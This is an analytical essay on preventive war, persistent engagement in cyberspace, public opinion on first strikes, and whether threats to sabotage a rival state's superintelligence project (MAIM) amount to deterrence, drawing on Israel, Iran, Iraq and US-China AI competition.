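On October 7, 2023, Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza, where Israel had mostly held back from preventive strikes. Eisenkot had argued in an interview, reprinted in Pulse Nigeria's *The man who humbled Qasem Soleimani* (2024), for concentrating on Iran rather than on weaker enemies such as Hamas. In *The New Security Strategy*, Shelah (2026) blames the lack of warning partly on the campaign. He argues that the intelligence services spent years finding targets and so lost the skills they needed to notice that an enemy was changing. Schanzer, in *How Israel Can Defend Itself in the Future*, accepts that the campaign helped bring about the disaster but credits it with building the skills that Israel later used against Hezbollah and Iran. He defends the campaign as preparation for war, although its founders had valued it as a way to postpone one.

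Iran had shown restraint until April 2024, when it fired a large number of missiles at Israel two weeks after a senior Revolutionary Guards commander was killed in Damascus. Israel and its allies intercepted most of them. In December, rebels overthrew Assad, which did more to remove Iran from Syria than a decade of air strikes had done. Israel continued its operations there and moved troops into a buffer zone beyond the occupied Golan Heights.

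Shapira (2026), in *On the Evolving Security Doctrine*, calls the approach that followed "Ultra-Prevention". Israel now tries to stop almost any threat from emerging, almost regardless of the consequences, and has kept troops in Gaza, Lebanon and Syria to do so. Shapira says Israel has replaced deterrence with compellence. But he also says that, instead of trying to influence its enemies' intentions, Israel now degrades their capabilities directly, which in Schelling's terms is forcible offense rather than compellence.

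Under the old campaign, Hezbollah could avoid many strikes by not importing certain weapons, although Israel decided which weapons those were. Yiftah Ron Tal, a retired general, described the new policy in March 2026 as allowing nobody nearby to build "any capability" they could use against Israel. An enemy cannot comply with the new policy by giving up a few missiles, so restraint makes it little safer, and *q* in the earlier formula for deterrence comes close to *p*.

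Shelah rejects both the new policy and the old hope that enough attacks will frighten an enemy into lasting quiet. Israel's greatest victory, in June 1967, brought less than a year of calm. He believes military success must lead quickly to a political arrangement. His best example is the November 2024 ceasefire with Hezbollah, after which Israel attacked the group for almost a year and a half without a response. But Hezbollah had just lost a war, so the case is weak evidence of what limited strikes can achieve alone.

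### What continuous disruption would need against an AI rival

Shapira acknowledged in 2022 that the campaign might hold no lessons for American competition with China or Russia. One obstacle to applying it there is the strength of the target. Israel struck Syria often because nobody there could do it comparable harm, and it held back in Lebanon, where Hezbollah could. Lebanon is the better comparison for the United States and China in this respect, since each can do the other far more damage than Hezbollah could do to Israel.

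The United States and China would also lack Israel's air superiority. Israeli pilots flew with Russian consent over Syria, whose government had lost control of much of its territory. Neither the United States nor China could send aircraft over the other's data centers every ten days. The closest physical equivalent would be sabotaging a rival's equipment in a third country. Cyberattacks don't require aircraft, but the attacker must keep finding ways into networks as the defender repairs them.

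A rival's AI buildup would be partly visible, because chips have to be shipped and large data centers are hard to hide. Export controls can also slow the supply of chips without force, an option Israel did not have against Iran's arms convoys. But a state can copy an AI model or a training method without shipping anything across a border. And a data center's appearance does not show whether it is running an ordinary commercial service or the intelligence recursion that MAIM is meant to stop.

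Israel could also benefit from partial success. If it destroyed half of the missiles being shipped to Hezbollah, Hezbollah would have fewer to fire. Stopping half of a rival's attempts at superintelligence would bring much less safety if one success were enough for dominance. Suppose China made four separate attempts and the United States had an even chance of stopping each. The chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 percent. Delaying China would still be useful if the two governments used the time to reach an agreement, but repeated sabotage would make that agreement harder to negotiate.

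## Persistent engagement in cyberspace

In 2018 US Cyber Command, which runs American military operations on computer networks, adopted a policy of continuous disruption much like Israel's campaign in Syria. Israeli officers said their strikes would deter, but the scholars behind the American policy thought deterrence was the wrong way to think about most hacking. They called what states do to each other online "competition", a word that could also describe quiet interference with a rival's AI project.

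### The case against cyber deterrence

The Cipher Brief's *Triggering the New Forever War, in Cyberspace* traces the policy to articles that Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett published in 2016 and 2017. They start from the fact that the internet keeps rivals in constant contact. No border separates a state's hackers from the networks they want to enter, and changing technology keeps creating new weaknesses. In The National Interest's *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*, they conclude that security depends on "seizing and sustaining the initiative" in exploiting such weaknesses. A state that waits for an attack and then retaliates leaves the initiative to its rival.

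Hacking also brings easy gains that are each too small to fight over but add up. Suppose an attacker gains 1 from an intrusion and loses 4 from the likely response, such as sanctions. By the earlier formula for deterrence, the threat works only if the attacker expects punishment more than one time in five. If the victim punishes one intrusion in ten, then over a hundred intrusions the attacker gains 90 from those that go unpunished and loses 40 from the rest. The victim could threaten a much harsher response, but few governments would believe a threat to bomb a country over stolen blueprints.

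This reasoning works for small, frequent intrusions, but it does not show that deterrence fails against large attacks. In its cyber strategy, the Department of Defense (2018) described competitors that were unwilling to risk armed conflict with the United States and were hacking it instead, which suggests that deterrence was working at the level of armed conflict.

In *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition and Deterrence in Cyberspace*, Miller and Pollard (2019) support continuous operations but oppose giving up on deterrence. A government can answer hacking with indictments, sanctions or military action, and it can deter by denial if its networks recover quickly. They argue that if it stops using these tools, the claim that deterrence does not work online becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy.

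### From "defend forward" to the 2026 strategy

Persistent engagement is Cyber Command's term for contesting rival hackers continuously in peacetime instead of waiting for an attack. The Defense Department's related policy, defend forward, means acting to "disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source", usually a foreign network, even when that activity falls below the level of armed conflict.

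Under the department's 2015 strategy, American forces were to "be prepared to defend" the country. War on the Rocks' *Defending Forward* points out that the 2018 strategy dropped "be prepared". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2018), the mission also grew, from protecting the department's own networks under the earlier policy of "active cyber defense" to defending forward against all threats.

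The 2018 strategy still relied on deterrence against cyberattacks serious enough to count as a use of force. The department wanted to "preempt, defeat, or deter" attacks on critical infrastructure, but did not say when it would do each. Stopping a hacking campaign that is already under way is neither preemption nor prevention, because the harm has begun. Breaking into a rival's network to stop a campaign the rival has only started to plan is a small anticipatory attack.

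Under President Joe Biden, the Department of Defense's *2023 Cyber Strategy* (2023) kept both policies. It reports that cyber capabilities do little to deter adversaries when a state holds them in reserve or uses them alone. Cyber Command had turned away from deterrence five years earlier, but the department was again citing it as a reason for continuous operations, which it expected to strengthen deterrence if the government combined them with its other instruments of power.

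*President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), which the White House published in March, uses neither "persistent engagement" nor "defend forward", but it promises to defeat adversaries "before they breach our networks and systems". Experts writing in RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?* (2026) disagreed about how new this was. James Lewis called the emphasis on preemptive disruption a major departure, while Erica Lonergan saw continuity since 2018 and a growing consensus for acting through "preventive or pre-emptive logics". Lonergan is closer to the truth, since the 2018 strategy already mentioned preempting attacks and halting them at their source.

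Lonergan also found the policy's relationship to deterrence as confused as ever. The White House titled the relevant chapter "Shape Adversary Behavior", which suggests compellence, but much of the chapter is about defeating adversaries by force, whatever they decide to do. In September, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* that the Pentagon was about to issue its own new strategy, emphasizing offensive operations and AI.

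### The Internet Research Agency operation

The best-known example of defending forward is a 2018 operation against the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that had used fake social media accounts to influence American voters. Cyber Command wanted to keep the company from interfering in that year's congressional elections. Judging from press reports, Miller and Pollard concluded that the operation had reduced the company's ability to cause trouble, with no apparent retaliation. They thought it might discourage later attacks or lead Russia to get better at them.

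The operation could succeed without deterring anyone. Miller and Pollard quote Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official, who wrote that sometimes "you just have to stop adversaries from punching you". It also had an advantage that few other operations share, because the disruption only had to last until the election was over. An AI project has no such end date, and its engineers can start again the week after a disruption.

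### Escalation, allies and uncertain results

Critics have worried most about escalation. The evidence so far is mostly reassuring, since about three decades of hacking between great powers have not led to war between them. In *Through Persistent Engagement, the U.S. Can Influence ‘Agreed Competition’* (2019), Fischerkeller and Harknett attribute this to "agreed competition", in which rivals want to gain an advantage without going to war and learn each other's limits by acting and watching the response. Miller and Pollard reply that the United States never agreed to the theft of its companies' secrets or to interference in its elections, and that calling such acts competition makes them sound acceptable.

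Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, offer another explanation for the calm. (This is Jack Snyder, not Glenn Snyder, who distinguished punishment from denial.) Great powers have avoided attacking each other by any means in recent decades, so quiet in cyberspace may only reflect the wider peace. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argued that the effect of hacking depends on the political situation. In calm periods it can release pressure, because states hack each other instead of doing something worse. When crises are frequent or the stakes seem existential, a hack may set off a crisis. Once war looks likely, Healey and Jervis expect states to be tempted to use cyberattacks early, because these work best as a surprise.

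Two episodes show how hacking can provoke a response without leading to war. Miller and Pollard link Iran's attacks on Western banks and the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012 and 2013 partly to Stuxnet. A state can also retaliate for an operation that its leader only imagined. Healey and Snyder recount that, according to US intelligence agencies, Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 American election partly because he believed the United States had directed the Panama Papers leak and the Olympic doping scandal to discredit Russia.

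A second objection is that stopping hackers at the source may mean operating on a friendly country's network, since hackers often work through computers in other countries. The Defense Department's best answer is its "hunt forward" operations, in which Americans work with a partner to find intruders on the partner's networks, but this answer covers only operations the ally knows about. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran, and the Threats* notes that offensive operations also need allied help with access and coordination, and that the 2026 strategy has no framework for obtaining it. The same problem would arise if a Chinese company trained its AI in a data center in a country friendly to the United States.

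It is also hard to tell whether persistent engagement works. After eight years of the policy, Healey and Snyder see no obvious fall in the number or severity of attacks by other states. They add that Cyber Command's reports to Congress list dozens of activities but no case in which an adversary backed down. In *The Cyber Gap*, Ferren, Segal and Doshi find that the United States still lacks a credible deterrent against Chinese hacking. Supporters can answer that attacks might have grown faster without the policy, and some successes may be secret. But Healey asked in 2018 for criteria that would show whether the policy was failing, and without them supporters can cite any result as a reason to continue it.

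Healey and Snyder think diplomacy has done better. They credit sustained pressure from the Obama administration with a steep drop in China's theft of commercial secrets. The drop may not have lasted, since Miller and Pollard wrote in 2019 that the theft was continuing "apace". Even so, Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett (2026) report in *A Rejoinder to Healey and Snyder* that the theory behind persistent engagement now permeates many countries' national cyber strategies. This suggests that governments find the theory useful, but it doesn't show that the theory has made cyberspace more stable.

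### What "competition" explains about AI sabotage

A government that secretly corrupted a rival's training data or slowed its computers could describe this as ongoing competition rather than deterrence or war. The label would suit the covert rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder. It also fits the tabletop exercises in which both sides sabotaged each other while continuing to build, because each was trying to slow the other down without persuading it to stop or going to war.

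The theory calls this kind of act a "cyber fait accompli", a limited gain that one state takes at another's expense without asking it for anything. A War on the Rocks review of the three scholars' book lists the destruction of Iranian centrifuges and North Korea's thefts of cryptocurrency as examples. So the competition label already covers sabotage of a program that a government prized. Lindsay offers another label of this kind in *Cyber Conflict as an Intelligence Contest*, comparing hacking to the older rivalry between spies and counterspies.

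Defending forward was meant to stop hostile operations against the United States, and Cyber Command could cite the Internet Research Agency's earlier interference as justification. Calling the sabotage of a Chinese training run "defending forward" obscures a change of target, because a training run is not an operation against anyone. The sabotage would disable something China might misuse later, which makes it preventive even if it is quiet and does little damage.

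Treating the sabotage of data centers as competition also obscures a conflict with rules the United States says it supports. In 2018 the Defense Department endorsed a UN norm against damaging civilian critical infrastructure in peacetime. The White House's 2026 strategy counts data centers among America's critical infrastructure and says that American responses to cyber threats will not be confined to cyberspace. Washington would therefore be unlikely to treat the sabotage of an American data center as competition.

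### When the target is vital

Competition in cyberspace has stayed limited partly because rivals could bear each loss. Healey and Snyder distinguish a balanced competition, in which nobody expects to dominate, from a competition for dominance, in which the loser must live under the winner's rules. Rivals competing for dominance take greater risks before they give in, and limits on their behavior become more valuable but harder to agree on. MAIM's proponents believe that sole control of superintelligence would bring dominance. If they are right, a race to build it is a competition for dominance, and the record of restraint in ordinary hacking is a poor guide to how rivals would behave.

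Suppose China would lose 1,000 units of value by losing the race and 10 by retaliating for sabotage. If retaliation would undo the damage, China should tolerate an operation that raises its chance of losing the race by half a percentage point, an expected loss of 5, but retaliate against one that raises it by five points, an expected loss of 50. An operation large enough to change the outcome of the race is therefore also large enough to be worth retaliating against. The saboteur does not know how much China values these outcomes, and Miller and Pollard warn that underestimating how much a rival values a target could cause unintended escalation.

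Secret operations may also be badly suited to the task. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, argues that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent, because they depend on exploiting a system in secret. A hurried or very damaging operation is easier to discover. Stopping a rival on the verge of superintelligence would be about as important and urgent as a goal can be. A state can describe small delays to an AI project as competition, but probably not the disabling of a project that the target's government considers vital.

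### Secret sabotage deters only if the target suspects it

As with Stuxnet, interference that stays secret cannot warn anyone. If a training run fails and the engineers blame their own code, they will fix the code and try again. They might give up on a method because the saboteur has deceived them into thinking it does not work, but this is not deterrence.

Suspicion of sabotage can deter if the target comes to expect that its next attempt will fail too. But large training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, and a government that knows its rival practices sabotage may blame the rival for accidents, as Putin blamed Washington for the doping scandal. It may then see no point in restraint because it expects more sabotage whatever it does.

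A government can advertise its abilities without admitting to any particular operation. In its 2026 strategy, the White House boasts of a part in the attack on Iran's nuclear sites and puts adversaries "on notice". Earlier administrations kept largely quiet about what American hackers could do, according to CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* China can infer from the boast that the United States may be able to interfere with its AI projects, but the boast, like the published proposal for strikes, contains no red line and no assurance. If Washington added them, China could no longer treat an attack on its laboratories as part of the routine hacking that both governments prefer to ignore.

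## Public and allied support for striking first

A government can sabotage a rival's computers in secret without first persuading voters or allies, but it can't hide the bombing of a rival's laboratories and has to defend the attack at home and abroad. Pollsters and political scientists have asked people about preventive attacks for decades, mostly in the United States and mostly about nuclear weapons. Most Americans dislike preventive attack as a general policy, but many support it against a particular enemy.

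### Whether people tell preemption from prevention

In *Law and Public Intuition on the Use of Force, Part 2*, Anderson and Reiss (2018) tested how much the imminence of a threat matters. They asked 1,000 American internet users which actions by a foreign country would justify the United States in using force. The actions ranged from attempting a strike, to positioning forces for one, to improving the ability to strike or making verbal threats. Some questions described a conventional threat and others a nuclear one.

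Support for a conventional American response was at most three percentage points higher when the threat was nuclear rather than conventional. The difference was larger for American nuclear use, but only when the threat was imminent. If the other country attempted a nuclear strike, 42.8 percent thought American nuclear use would be justified, compared with 32 percent if it attempted a conventional strike. If it only improved its weapons or made threats, few respondents approved of American nuclear use, whether the threat was nuclear or conventional.

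Anderson and Reiss found little public support for the Bush administration's case for striking nuclear threats earlier. But they deliberately excluded attacks meant to destroy a nuclear program, so their results do not cover a raid like the one on Osirak.

Polls from 2002 come closer to that case. In *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?*, Silverstone (2003) cites a Pew survey in which 63 percent of Americans thought preemption, in Bush's broad sense, was an effective way to deal with rogue states. When they had to choose between preemption and deterrence, 66 percent chose deterrence and 25 percent preemption.

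According to Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War*, many more Americans accepted a preventive attack once the question specified chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and identified the country building them as Iran. Naming Iran may explain most of the increase, since Anderson and Reiss found that nuclear weapons alone made little difference to support, though the two surveys asked different questions.

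In October 2002, some senators who understood the distinction between preemptive and preventive war still voted to authorize a preventive war against Iraq. Senator Richard Durbin proposed authorizing force only against "an imminent threat posed by Iraq", which would have turned a preventive resolution into a preemptive one. Thirty senators voted for his amendment, and after it failed, eight of them voted for the original resolution. Silverstone also counted 22 senators who explicitly rejected preventive war as an American strategy, nine of whom voted for the resolution.

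### Rising powers, democracies and UN approval

The usual motive for preventive war is fear of a rival's growing strength. In *Rising Power on the Mind*, Tingley tested whether ordinary people share that fear. In the winter of 2013–14 he recruited 1,372 Americans online and told them that the United States shared a fictional island with another country, which was now asking for a small part of the American share. Some participants read that the other country would become slightly more powerful, and others read that it would become much more powerful.

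People were significantly more likely to reject the request, and so start a conflict, when they expected a large shift in power. Their most common explanation was that the United States should act while it was still stronger. The effect disappeared when the story added that both countries would publicly agree to the new division of the island, even though nothing in the story forced the rising country to keep its word. This gives some hope that assurances can restrain preventive attacks, although people may trust a promise about an imaginary island more easily than one from a real rival.

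Tomz and Weeks (2013), in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, asked people in the United States and Britain about a preventive strike on a country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. Some versions described the country as a democracy and others did not. In both samples, support for a strike was more than ten percentage points lower when the country was a democracy. People saw a democracy as less threatening and felt worse about attacking it. Their expectations about the cost of a strike explained little of the difference. Every version described the same distant danger, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have preferred to wait until the danger was imminent.

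In Brazil and China, United Nations approval had a larger effect on support for using force than whether the target was a democracy. Once the questions specified whether the UN had approved, Chinese respondents did not seem to care what kind of government the target had. American support for invading Iraq also depended partly on backing from allies. Outside approval may affect public support mainly through politicians and commentators, since many voters take their cues from them.

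Since China could veto UN approval for a strike on its own territory, Washington would have to rely on its allies, as it relied on the Organization of American States in 1962.

### Whether the official label changes minds

A researcher could measure the effect of the word "deterrence" by describing the same strike to all respondents and randomly labeling it deterrence, preemption or preventive war for each one. No such experiment is known. Ordinary polls offer indirect evidence, because their results vary greatly with what respondents are asked to consider.

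In 2012 Pew asked Americans whether it was more important to prevent Iran from developing nuclear weapons, even if that meant military action, or to avoid a military conflict, even if Iran then developed them. Prevention was the choice of 58 percent, and 30 percent chose avoiding conflict. *U.S. Public Support for Attacking Iran Much Weaker Than It Appears*, in The American Conservative, made the fair objection that the wording assumes an attack would work.

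In an April 2026 CNBC survey, voters' views of the Iran war depended on which of its effects they were asked to consider. *Most Americans say there was not sufficient reason to start war* (Guskin, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought the war was not worth it considering the financial cost or the rise in gas prices, and seven in ten thought so considering American military casualties. But 53 percent thought it was worth it considering that it had disrupted Iran's ability to develop nuclear weapons. A government that mentions only the purpose of a strike is therefore likely to find more support than one that also mentions the casualties and financial cost.

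Claims of imminence seem to persuade mainly people who already support the president. The White House called Iran an "imminent and direct threat", according to PBS. In March, Quinnipiac University asked 1,002 registered voters whether Iran had "posed an imminent military threat to the United States" before the fighting (*U.S. Military Action Against Iran*, 2026). Fifty-five percent said no and 39 percent said yes. Similarly, 53 percent opposed the war and 40 percent supported it.

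The party breakdown makes it doubtful that people supported the war because they thought the threat was imminent, as the similarity might suggest. Among Republicans, 74 percent saw an imminent threat, compared with 12 percent of Democrats, a gap too wide to come from different readings of the intelligence. Many people probably based their view of the threat on their view of the president. Since 85 percent of Republicans supported the war, at least 11 percent of Republicans supported it without saying that the threat had been imminent.

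### Support after casualties and mistakes

Before the invasion of Iraq, Pew asked Americans whether they favored or opposed "taking military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule". From late 2001 to January 2003, support for using force to remove him never fell below 50 percent in the polls that Silverstone collected. In four polls between August 2002 and January 2003, support ranged from 53 to 68 percent in general, but only from 41 to 48 percent if American casualties were high. Opponents most often cited military and civilian casualties (24 percent). Only 9 percent said that Iraq had not hurt the United States or that preemption was unjustified.

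Committed supporters of a first strike are less swayed by deaths on the other side. Hot Air's *One-third of Americans would support a preemptive nuclear strike on North Korea* (2019) describes a survey of 3,000 Americans by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and YouGov. In the survey's scenario, North Korea tested a long-range missile and the US government was considering its response. Most respondents opposed a strike. Among many who favored one, support did not fall significantly when the attack would be nuclear and would probably kill a million North Korean civilians.

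Less evidence exists on how public support changes when the intelligence behind an attack proves wrong. In the first days of the Iraq war, about seven in ten Americans thought that invading was the right decision. Five years later, fewer than four in ten did. By then investigators had failed to find the weapons, but thousands of American soldiers had also died, so it is unclear how much of the decline was due to the intelligence failure. An experiment could separate the two effects by telling some people that the intelligence had been wrong and others that many soldiers had died.

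Public support for attacking Iran was also lower when the toll was higher. Jewish Insider's *New Reagan Institute polling finds widespread approval for Trump's strikes against Iran* (2025) reports widespread approval in a survey taken about four months after the June 2025 strikes, when the fighting seemed to be over. Polls taken within days of those strikes had been less favorable. The longer war that began in February 2026 was unpopular almost immediately. In its first weeks, support was 40 percent in the Quinnipiac poll and 44 percent in a Marist poll that Loffman (2026) reported in *Majority of Americans oppose military action in Iran, new poll finds*, while a Fox News poll found voters evenly divided.

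By July, after a ceasefire had collapsed, Quinnipiac University (2026) found 34 percent in support of the war with Iran and 60 percent opposed. The Jerusalem Post's *One in three American back US, Iran war* reports that approval in Reuters/Ipsos polls stayed below 40 percent throughout, unlike in the opening months of other recent conflicts. In a June poll by CBS News (2026), most Americans suspected that the war had not stopped Iran's nuclear program and thought it had not been worth the costs.

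The Bush administration made its case on Iraq more successfully in 2002. In October of that year, Pew found that 48 percent thought the president had explained his goals there clearly and 45 percent thought he had not. When Change Research's *Voters Question U.S. Military Action in Iran* repeated the question about Iran, the figures were 35 and 58 percent.

Even in November 2026, polls on the war were mixed. Lange (2026), in *Most Americans want new Democratic Congress to end Trump's Iran war*, reports that 71 percent wanted Congress to pass legislation ending the conflict. In a Reagan Institute survey from the same month, approval of the war had slipped, but a majority wanted to expand the air campaign (RealClearPolitics, *Reagan Institute Poll*, 2026). Some people may have wanted a bigger air campaign as a way to finish the war, or the wording of the questions may have influenced their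 answers.

Trump started the war despite public opposition. According to RealClearPolitics, the war was one of the issues that lost Republicans control of both chambers of Congress. Voters may therefore be better able to punish a preventive attack afterward than to prevent it.

### What allied governments did

In 2003 Britain, Australia and Poland sent troops to help invade Iraq, while France and Germany opposed the war. Turkey's parliament failed to approve an American request to invade northern Iraq from Turkey, so a US division had to go to Kuwait. Allied opposition limited what US forces could do, as it had with American bombers in the early Cold War.

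Allies were more sympathetic to the attacks on Iran in June 2025. The leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies that includes the United States, affirmed Israel's right to defend itself and said Iran could never have a nuclear weapon. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said Israel was doing the "dirty work" for everyone. President Emmanuel Macron of France shared the aim but said the American strikes had no legal basis.

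Both attacks were preventive, so this label does not explain the difference. The June 2025 strikes were short, required no allied troops and served a goal that European governments had pursued for two decades. Macron's position also resembles that of Britain, which backed the Cuban quarantine in 1962 despite legal doubts.

Allies would find it much harder to support a strike on Chinese data centers. Japan and South Korea host American bases within range of Chinese missiles, so they would share the danger of retaliation whether or not Washington consulted them. Neither has a long-standing policy that China must not develop advanced AI.

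### How far the results apply to AI and China

There is no known survey about attacking or sabotaging a foreign AI project. The closest is *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), which surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany, about military uses of AI. People who considered AI beneficial were much more supportive of these uses. Unexpectedly, people who perceived greater risks from AI also tended to be more supportive. Fear of AI might therefore lead the public to want more AI for its own country rather than attacks on a rival's project.

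Tingley's experiment is probably a better guide than the nuclear surveys, because MAIM also concerns a large and lasting shift in power. The experiment suggests that many Americans would understand the case for acting before China pulled ahead, and that a public agreement could weaken that case. Horschig's (2021) survey experiments in Israel and the United States suggest that reminding people of their own death makes them more willing to support extreme measures such as nuclear strikes. Warnings that superintelligence could kill everyone might have a similar effect.

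However, support for invading Iraq fell below half when people imagined several thousand American casualties, and a war with China could kill far more. Hostility toward China would not by itself make up for this. In the Reagan Institute's 2025 survey, nearly half of Americans named China as the greatest threat to their country and only 3 percent named Iran, yet they approved of bombing Iran. Americans seem to support an attack only when the target cannot do much harm in return.

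Many people might also regard data centers as civilian buildings. In a Marquette Law School poll that Guskin cites, 62 percent of Americans said that Iran's bridges and power plants were civilian infrastructure and should not be attacked. A data center that runs ordinary commercial services would invite the same objection.

Sabotage by cyberattack would probably be more popular than a strike with conventional weapons. Americans who compare the two prefer cyberattacks even when the expected deaths and the chance of success are the same. That preference favors the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder. If the threat came to depend on missiles, a president would have to justify a war with a nuclear power to voters who turned against a war with Iran.

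## Whether a threat to disable a program is deterrence

Voters might accept a strike on a rival's AI project whether or not the threat behind it was deterrence. People who call MAIM deterrence can argue that the target escapes attack by holding back. They can also argue that the threat is deterrence by denial, because the prospect of sabotage makes a bid for superintelligence look futile.

### What the target saves by holding back

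MAIM's proponents used the first defense in TIME, writing that the expectation of "preemptive sabotage" may deter states from seeking unilateral power at all. Under Schelling's conditions, such deterrence requires a line the target can recognize, a threat it believes, and an assurance that it will be safe if it stays behind the line.

The target must also be better off halting than being struck. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in March 2025 that it might not be. In a passage quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, they wrote that halting would entail "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", because the state loses its program either way.

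Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, a strike on its program would succeed 80 percent of the time, and halting the program and losing it to a strike are both worth zero. Continuing is then worth 0.2 × 100 = 20 on average, so the state continues. It would continue even if the strike succeeded 99 percent of the time, because continuing would still be worth 1 on average. In the earlier condition for deterrence, (*p* − *q*)(*C* + *R*) > (1 − *p*)*B*, the RAND objection amounts to setting *C* + *R*, the damage beyond the loss of the program, to zero. The left side is then zero, so the threat fails to deter the state.

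The threat can work if a successful strike also takes from the state something that it would keep by halting. With a further penalty of 30, continuing is worth 20 − 0.8 × 30 = −4, so halting is better. Any penalty above 25 would be enough. But the state may think it could suffer the penalty even if it halts. If it puts that chance at *q*, halting is worth −30*q*. Once *q* is above about 13 percent, that is worse than −4, so the threat fails.

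The attack that disables a program can also impose the penalty. A state that stops short of an intelligence recursion keeps its data centers and can go on selling ordinary AI services from them, while a missile strike would destroy that business too. If the business is worth 30, the strike already includes the penalty. The RAND objection is therefore strongest when the threatener wants a rival to give up advanced AI altogether, and weaker when the threatener forbids only one method of research. But the attacks least likely to start a war, such as sabotage that spoils a training run and leaves the building intact, are also the least likely to deter, because they take away little that the state would have kept by halting.

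Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can still slow a determined rival or steer it toward less risky methods. This supports the deterrence label mainly through steering, which gives the target a choice other than halting. Suppose a slower program, with people directing the research, is worth 40 and draws no attack. Racing is still worth only 20, so the state chooses the slower program even without any further penalty. The threat has deterred a recursion, but not AI development. This works only as long as the slower program does not seem likely to produce superintelligence too. If it does, the threatener will want to stop that program as well, and the target must again choose between halting and being struck.

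The target also has to consider what the threatener will do with its own AI. Halting is worth less than zero if it leaves a rival free to build superintelligence first. Suppose this fear lowers the value of both halting and being struck to −50. The penalty of 30 then lowers the value of being struck to −80, so continuing is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 80 = −44. That is still better than halting, so the target continues. A useful assurance would therefore have to limit the threatener's own research as well as its attacks. Delaney thinks China might offer one, because a government worried enough about superintelligence to attack American projects would probably also limit its own projects in exchange for an American slowdown.

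### Which part of the threat is credible

Governments often doubt threats of punishment because carrying them out would hurt the punisher too. Mueller, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), points out that some threats avoid this problem because carrying them out would benefit the threatener. A threat to sabotage a dangerous project seems to be one of them, since a state that fears a rival's superintelligence gains from disabling the project whether or not it gave a warning first.

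Disabling a project takes away only what the target would also lose by halting it, so halting is the better choice only if continuing brings a further penalty. Once the project is in ruins, the threatener has little to gain from inflicting that penalty and may risk a war by doing so. The threat to disable the project is therefore the easiest part to believe but deters the least. The main exception is when the strike itself causes further damage, such as the loss of a commercial data center.

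The threatener's interest in sabotage also weakens its assurance that it will spare a project that complies. If it gains by disabling a project that has crossed the line, it may also gain by disabling one that has stopped just short of it.

The threat's credibility also depends on who is ahead. Mueller, recalling the earlier RAND essay, notes that a state losing the race might willingly give up its own AI project to disable its opponent's more valuable one. The leader may therefore be unable to protect its project by threatening to sabotage the laggard's in return. Each side is vulnerable under MAIM, but the leader has more to lose from an exchange of attacks, so the laggard's threat is easier to believe.

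Mazarr adds that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes could prevent the strike, which he compares to a veto over the rival's threat. The example therefore applies the penalty only when a strike succeeds, since a state that already had superintelligence might be impossible to punish.

### Whether the target can know the line

MIRI's Abecassis lists seven conditions for deterrence, three of which concern the red line. A state must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the line, and the state making the threat must be able to detect a crossing and communicate the line clearly. The other four conditions are a credible capability, a credible will to use it, a threatened loss that outweighs the possible gain, and a target that responds to losses and gains. Abecassis thinks MAIM's main problem is that it lacks a workable red line.

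He argues that waiting for a recursion means reacting as late as possible. The same AI that writes software for a company might soon help invent a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. Setting an earlier threshold is difficult because AI abilities tend to improve together, so a model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research. Developers also cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can make it more capable after training by giving it better tools.

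Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to be slow enough to stop, but if it isn't, they think inspections could support an earlier line. Mazarr doubts there will be a distinct threshold because he expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and to arrive unevenly across fields.

Abecassis and Mazarr describe different futures, and each poses a problem for MAIM. If a recursion takes days, rivals may have a clear event to react to but no time to strike. Progress over many years gives them time but no clear event. MAIM is most plausible between these extremes, when rivals can recognize a recursion and still have time to stop it.

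Whoever makes the threat must also be able to see what the rival is doing. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that computing power, chips and data centers are the easiest to watch but may be poor measures of progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less money and infrastructure than leading American models, partly because of better algorithms. Arnold also points out that at least a dozen American laboratories were developing frontier AI, some at several sites, and that a government might spread false information to make its progress look slower. Even successful spying could cause trouble, because the target cannot easily tell whether a rival is monitoring its AI or stealing it.

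Arnold distinguishes two errors, which affect different terms in the condition for deterrence. Missing a dangerous project, for example one that uses a new model design, is a false negative and lowers *p*. Mistaking harmless work for a dangerous project is a false positive and raises *q*. In Arnold's example of a false positive, China buys advanced chips for a national cloud service, and American officials take the purchase for a bid for superintelligence.

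Suppose the threatener in the worked example detects only 60 percent of dangerous projects in time. The chance of a successful strike then falls from 80 to 48 percent, and the penalty needed to deter rises from 25 to about 108. The threatener could detect more projects by acting on weaker evidence, but it would then attack more states that had complied.

### Whether a vague line is enough

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need precise lines set in advance. They point out that the United States has not said exactly how destructive a cyberattack must be to bring nuclear retaliation, yet no cyberattack has taken down its power grid. They also note that laws often use loosely defined terms such as "reasonable". Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO member shoot one down, but it would probably be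 more aggressive if it knew that no member would.

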